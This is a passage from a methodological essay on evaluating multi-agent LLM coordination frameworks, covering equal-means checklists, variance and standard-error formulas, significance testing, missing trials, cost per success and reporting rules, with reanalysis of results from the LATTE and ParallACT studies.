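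The NP-Bench paper acknowledges that its comparison varies timing, information, assigned files and merge order together. Two more conditions would help to separate their effects. One would make the vague warning describe the exact change, without altering when it is sent. The other would keep the planned assignments and merge order but describe the change only vaguely. If the exact warning worked as well as the full plan, NP-Bench's result would mainly be due to the information agents receive.

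### A checklist for equal means

Before the trials, the designer should list every difference between the frameworks and decide which ones are part of the coordination method. LATTE's graph is part of its method, for example, but any team could receive advice about shared functions. Anything that isn't part of the method should be the same for every framework, including the single agent where it applies.

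| Means | What to check |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Every team gets the same task description and general advice. Each prompt mentions only actions that its agents can take. |
| Tools | Every team can read, edit and run files in the same way and in the same directory. Only the coordination tools differ. |
| Context limits | Every agent has the same maximum context and output length. If a framework shortens its agents' histories on purpose, a further run tests the effect. |
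| Rounds and time | A limit on tokens or time applies as well as the limit on rounds. Every team knows the limits, and pilot runs show that they are long enough. |
| Information | Every team can obtain the same facts and test results. If one condition delivers a fact earlier or more precisely, another condition delivers it without the coordination method. |
| Versions | Every framework uses a current release, or the report names the older one and explains the choice. |

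Frameworks can have equal means even if their prompts are worded differently. An instruction to "assign one function to each worker" doesn't apply to a team without a leader, which might instead need "claim a function before you edit it". The designer can have someone who knows each framework adapt the shared advice for it, and can then publish all the prompts.

Researchers should also put equal effort into tuning each framework. They tend to spend more time fixing problems in the framework they invented than in the ones they compare it with. To reduce this imbalance, they can give each framework the same number of development runs and let the baselines' developers check the set-up.

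## Counting trials, failures and costs

Two runs of one framework on one task can end differently, even when every framework has the same resources. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compares two runs of the same agent with the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each token, set to zero. In theory the runs should have been identical. Both began with the same 93 tokens, but then one proposed to "search for" a class in Django and the other to "check" the source code. The first run looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place. The second looked through a whole directory and solved the task.

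One study ran 12 configurations ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of a single configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The study calculated that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark for each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36.

### Repeating one instance and sampling many

LATTE has three tasks and uses the same instance of each in every trial. Ten trials on the text-processing library estimate how well a team does on that library and how much chance affects the result, but not how well the team would do on a library with different modules and dependencies.

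In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST, the US standards agency that published the work, notes in its summary, *New Report*, that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

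A formula from Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, shows how much each kind of trial helps. Suppose a team attempts $n$ instances $k$ times each, and each trial either succeeds or fails. If $\mu$ is the average chance of success over all possible instances, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that chance from one instance to another, the variance of the team's average score is

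$$\text{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\mu - \mu^2 - \sigma^2}{nk} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The first term is run-to-run noise, which shrinks as the total number of trials grows. The second comes from differences between instances, and only more instances reduce it. With $\mu = 0.6$ and $\sigma = 0.3$, the formula gives these standard errors:

| Instances | Trials of each | Total trials | Standard error (points) |
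|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 30 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 18 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 |

Running one library a thousand times instead of ten barely reduces the error. Running ten libraries once each halves it.

For a fixed number of trials, it is therefore best to use as many instances as possible, but somebody has to build and check them. If an instance costs $C_I$ to build and a trial costs $C_T$ to run, the best number of trials per instance is

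$$k = \sqrt{\frac{\mu - \mu^2 - \sigma^2}{\sigma^2} \cdot \frac{C_I}{C_T}}.$$

The 300 LATTE trials cost about $510, or $1.70 each, so one more repeat for all five teams on both models costs $17. If a new library cost $170 to build, the best number of repeats would be about four. When software can generate new instances for almost nothing, as with simulated datasets, most instances need only one trial. But the designer should still repeat some of them, because *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that a benchmark with a single run of everything can't measure run-to-run noise.

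The analysis also has to group trials by instance. If a team attempts ten instances ten times each, treating these as 100 independent trials gives a standard error of 5 points, half the correct figure in the table. The designer can instead average the ten trials of each instance and calculate the standard error from the ten averages. To compare two frameworks, the designer gives both the same instances, subtracts one framework's average from the other's on each instance, and calculates the standard error from the ten differences.

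This subtraction makes repeats more useful than the table suggests. A library that is hard for one framework is probably hard for the other, so much of the variation between instances cancels and what remains may be mostly run-to-run noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found this pattern in most comparisons between pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points to be distinguished if each answers once and the analysis ignores that they answered the same problems. Comparing them problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and averaging many answers to each problem reduces it to between 2 and 4. But HumanEval has many problems, and repeated runs on a single library can't show how much the gap between two frameworks would change on another library.

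Adding more instances of the same kind also has limited benefit. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how well rankings of models would hold up with new tasks and new harnesses, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding unlimited tasks to an existing benchmark would raise this reliability by at most about 0.10, because different harnesses favoured different models. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised it from 0.44 to 0.75. A coordination benchmark that tests only one or two models probably has a similar limit, since a framework that suits those models may not suit others.

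### LATTE's overall results

Mieczkowski and colleagues combined the results from the three tasks and both models in the table below. Tokens and minutes are averages over successful trials, and the last column shows the test of each team's accuracy against LATTE's.

| Team | Accuracy | Tokens | Minutes | p-value for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LATTE | 79.7% | 148,000 | 3.5 | – |
| Leaderless | 73.9% | 419,000 | 3.7 | 0.16 |
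| Leader and workers | 70.1% | 379,000 | 5.9 | 0.04 |
| Static graph | 57.6% | 297,000 | 6.0 | below 0.01 |
| MetaGPT | 33.9% | 397,000 | 11.5 | below 0.01 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two teams were equally good. At the usual threshold of 0.05, LATTE was significantly more accurate than every team except the leaderless one. It also used significantly fewer tokens than all four teams (p < 0.01) and was significantly faster than all but the leaderless team (p = 0.34).

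The token and time tests were one-sided, so they could only provide evidence that LATTE was better. This roughly halves the p-value. A one-sided test is reasonable if a result in the other direction would not matter, but someone choosing a framework would want to know if LATTE was worse. If the accuracy tests were one-sided too, two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.08 instead of 0.04, and 0.32 instead of 0.16.

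The researchers also ran 12 tests, comparing LATTE with four teams on three measures. If all the teams were equally good and the tests were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The simplest correction divides this threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.004. LATTE's accuracy lead over the leader-and-workers team doesn't meet the corrected threshold.

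In the comparison with the leaderless team, by contrast, pooling the tasks hides a clear difference. LATTE's 13-point lead on the library task has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to luck. The pooled data mix the library scores with scores near 100% from the other two tasks, and the large differences between tasks obscure the gap between teams.

A better analysis finds the gap on each task first. The rounded scores give gaps of 3 points on data analysis, 0 on debugging and 13 on the library, for an average of 5.3. What this average proves depends on the claim:

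- For these three instances, only run-to-run noise matters. The average gap has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the p-value is far below 0.001.
- For collaborative tasks in general, the evidence consists of three gaps that vary widely. The standard error is about 3.9 points, and a two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.31.

So LATTE was almost certainly more accurate than the leaderless team on these instances, but the study can't show that it would be more accurate on others.

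ParallACT has many instances, so Mediratta and colleagues could compare arrangements pair by pair. They used McNemar's test, which counts only the instances that one arrangement solved and the other didn't. For example, Opus agents with the best messaging arrangement solved 16 of the 50 contradictory pairs, and unaware agents solved eight. The two-sided p-value was 0.04, which would be consistent with ten pairs that only the communicating agents solved and two that only the unaware agents solved. If the arrangements were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, as often as 12 tosses of a fair coin give at least ten heads or at least ten tails.

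### Trials that go missing

Four of the static graph's 20 trials seem to be missing from its debugging average. Its reported success rate is 44%, with a standard error of 13 points, and 7 successes in 16 trials would give 43.75% and a standard error of 12.8 points. This is an inference from rounded figures, and Mieczkowski and colleagues don't report it. The success rate over all 20 trials would be 35% if the missing trials were all failures and 55% if they were all successes. LATTE did much better in either case, but missing trials could change the result of a closer comparison.

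MetaGPT's 32% likewise fits 6 successes in 19 trials. LATTE's reported average of 79.7% also seems to leave out some trials. Its three task scores average 78.7%, and rounding can't explain the difference. The reported average would fit if about two of its library trials, which had the lowest scores, were missing.

Leaving out unfinished runs can reverse a ranking. Suppose framework A finishes 12 of 20 runs and gets all 12 right, while framework B finishes all 20 and gets 16 right. A leads 100% to 80% if only finished runs count, but trails 60% to 80% if all runs count.

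*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach et al., 2026) tested single agents on four scientific tasks. The share of runs that submitted an answer in time ranged from 62% to 95% across the tasks. When the two smaller models had more time, more of their runs finished, but the average score of the finished runs fell. A reader who saw only that average would think that extra time had made the agents worse. The paper recommends reporting completion rates and confidence intervals with every score.

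A standard error can also make a small sample look conclusive. LATTE's debugging score appears as 100 ± 0 because the usual formula gives a standard error of zero when every trial succeeds. If that average includes all 20 trials, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 83% to 100%.

### Cost per success

The token and time figures in the overall results cover only successful trials. On debugging, a successful MetaGPT run used 236,000 tokens and a successful LATTE run used 227,000. But MetaGPT succeeded in only 32% of trials, and its figure leaves out the tokens used in the other 68%.

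If failed runs use as many tokens as successful ones, the cost per success is the cost of a run divided by the success rate.

| Team | Tokens per successful run | Success rate | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATTE | 227,000 | 100% | 227,000 |
| Static graph | 286,000 | 44% | 650,000 |
| Leader and workers | 642,000 | 90% | 713,000 |
| MetaGPT | 236,000 | 32% | 738,000 |
| Leaderless | 792,000 | 100% | 792,000 |

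MetaGPT uses more than three times as many tokens per success as LATTE and nearly as many as the leaderless team. The missing trials also affect this comparison. If the static graph's true success rate was 35%, its figure rises to 817,000 tokens per success, the highest of the five.

Failed runs may not cost the same as successful ones. A team that never passes the tests might continue until the round limit, or it might give up early. If a successful run costs $c_s$, a failed run costs $c_f$ and the success rate is $p$, the expected cost per success is

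$$c_s + \frac{1-p}{p}\,c_f.$$

MetaGPT has about 2.1 failures for every success. If each failure used 100,000 tokens, the total per success would be about 449,000 tokens. At 500,000 tokens per failure, it would be about 1.3 million. Mieczkowski and colleagues make a related adjustment in one chart, weighting costs by the share of trials that finished. But a finished run can still fail the tests, so designers should also publish the average token use of failed runs.

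Cost per success also assumes that a user can recognise a failure and try again, as the public tests allow on the debugging task. On the library task, a user may accept a bad result without knowing it, and token counts don't include any resulting harm.

Token counts are an imperfect measure of cost. In the LATTE study, GPT-5.2 used 97 million tokens and cost about $260, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 49 million and cost about $250. Averaging tokens over both models therefore gives more weight to GPT-5.2's behaviour than averaging dollars would.

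Output tokens also cost more than input tokens, and providers discount input that they have stored from an earlier call. Mediratta and colleagues allow for this by calculating

$$\text{cost} = \text{input} + \text{cache writes} + 0.1 \times \text{cache reads} + 5 \times \text{output}.$$

Suppose two teams each use 200,000 tokens, with no cached input, and an output token costs five times as much as an input token. If one team writes 10,000 of its tokens as output and the other writes 60,000, their costs equal those of 240,000 and 440,000 input tokens. Total token counts may therefore overstate the cost of a team whose agents reread long histories and understate the cost of one that repeatedly rewrites files.

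### Rules for reporting

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 announcement of draft guidance, describes consistent practices for evaluating AI as only beginning to emerge. Until there is an agreed standard, designers need to state their own rules before the trials start.

A run that reaches its limit on time, tokens or rounds should stay in the results. The grader can test whatever the team produced, or count the run as a failure if the task requires the team to declare that it is done. The average time of completed runs is misleading when many runs time out. The median over all runs is better, with each unfinished run counted as longer than the limit. If more than half of the runs don't finish, the report should give the median as above the limit.

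Runs that break because of a provider's outage are harder to classify. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists retry policies and time-outs among the causes of variation between trials. The LATTE study relied on the providers' own retry software and set no time limit on individual calls, so one slow reply could delay a whole round. A designer can set the same time limit and number of retries for every framework, then repeat a trial only if the log shows an outage. The designer should report the number of repeats for each framework, because a framework that makes more calls has more chances to hit an outage. If one call in 1,000 breaks a run, a team that makes 20 calls loses 2% of its runs and a team that makes 200 loses 18%. A user would have the same problem, so the designer should also publish the success rate with every broken run counted as a failure.

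A benchmark report should give the number of input, cached input and output tokens for each model, along with the prices and the date they applied, so that readers can recalculate the cost when prices change.

The report should give each model's exact version identifier, reasoning effort and temperature, and the dates of the trials. The dates matter because a provider may change the software that serves a model without changing the model's name. If all of one framework's trials ran in March and all of another's in April, such a change could look like a difference between the frameworks. Running the trials of all frameworks in random order over the same period spreads the effect across them.
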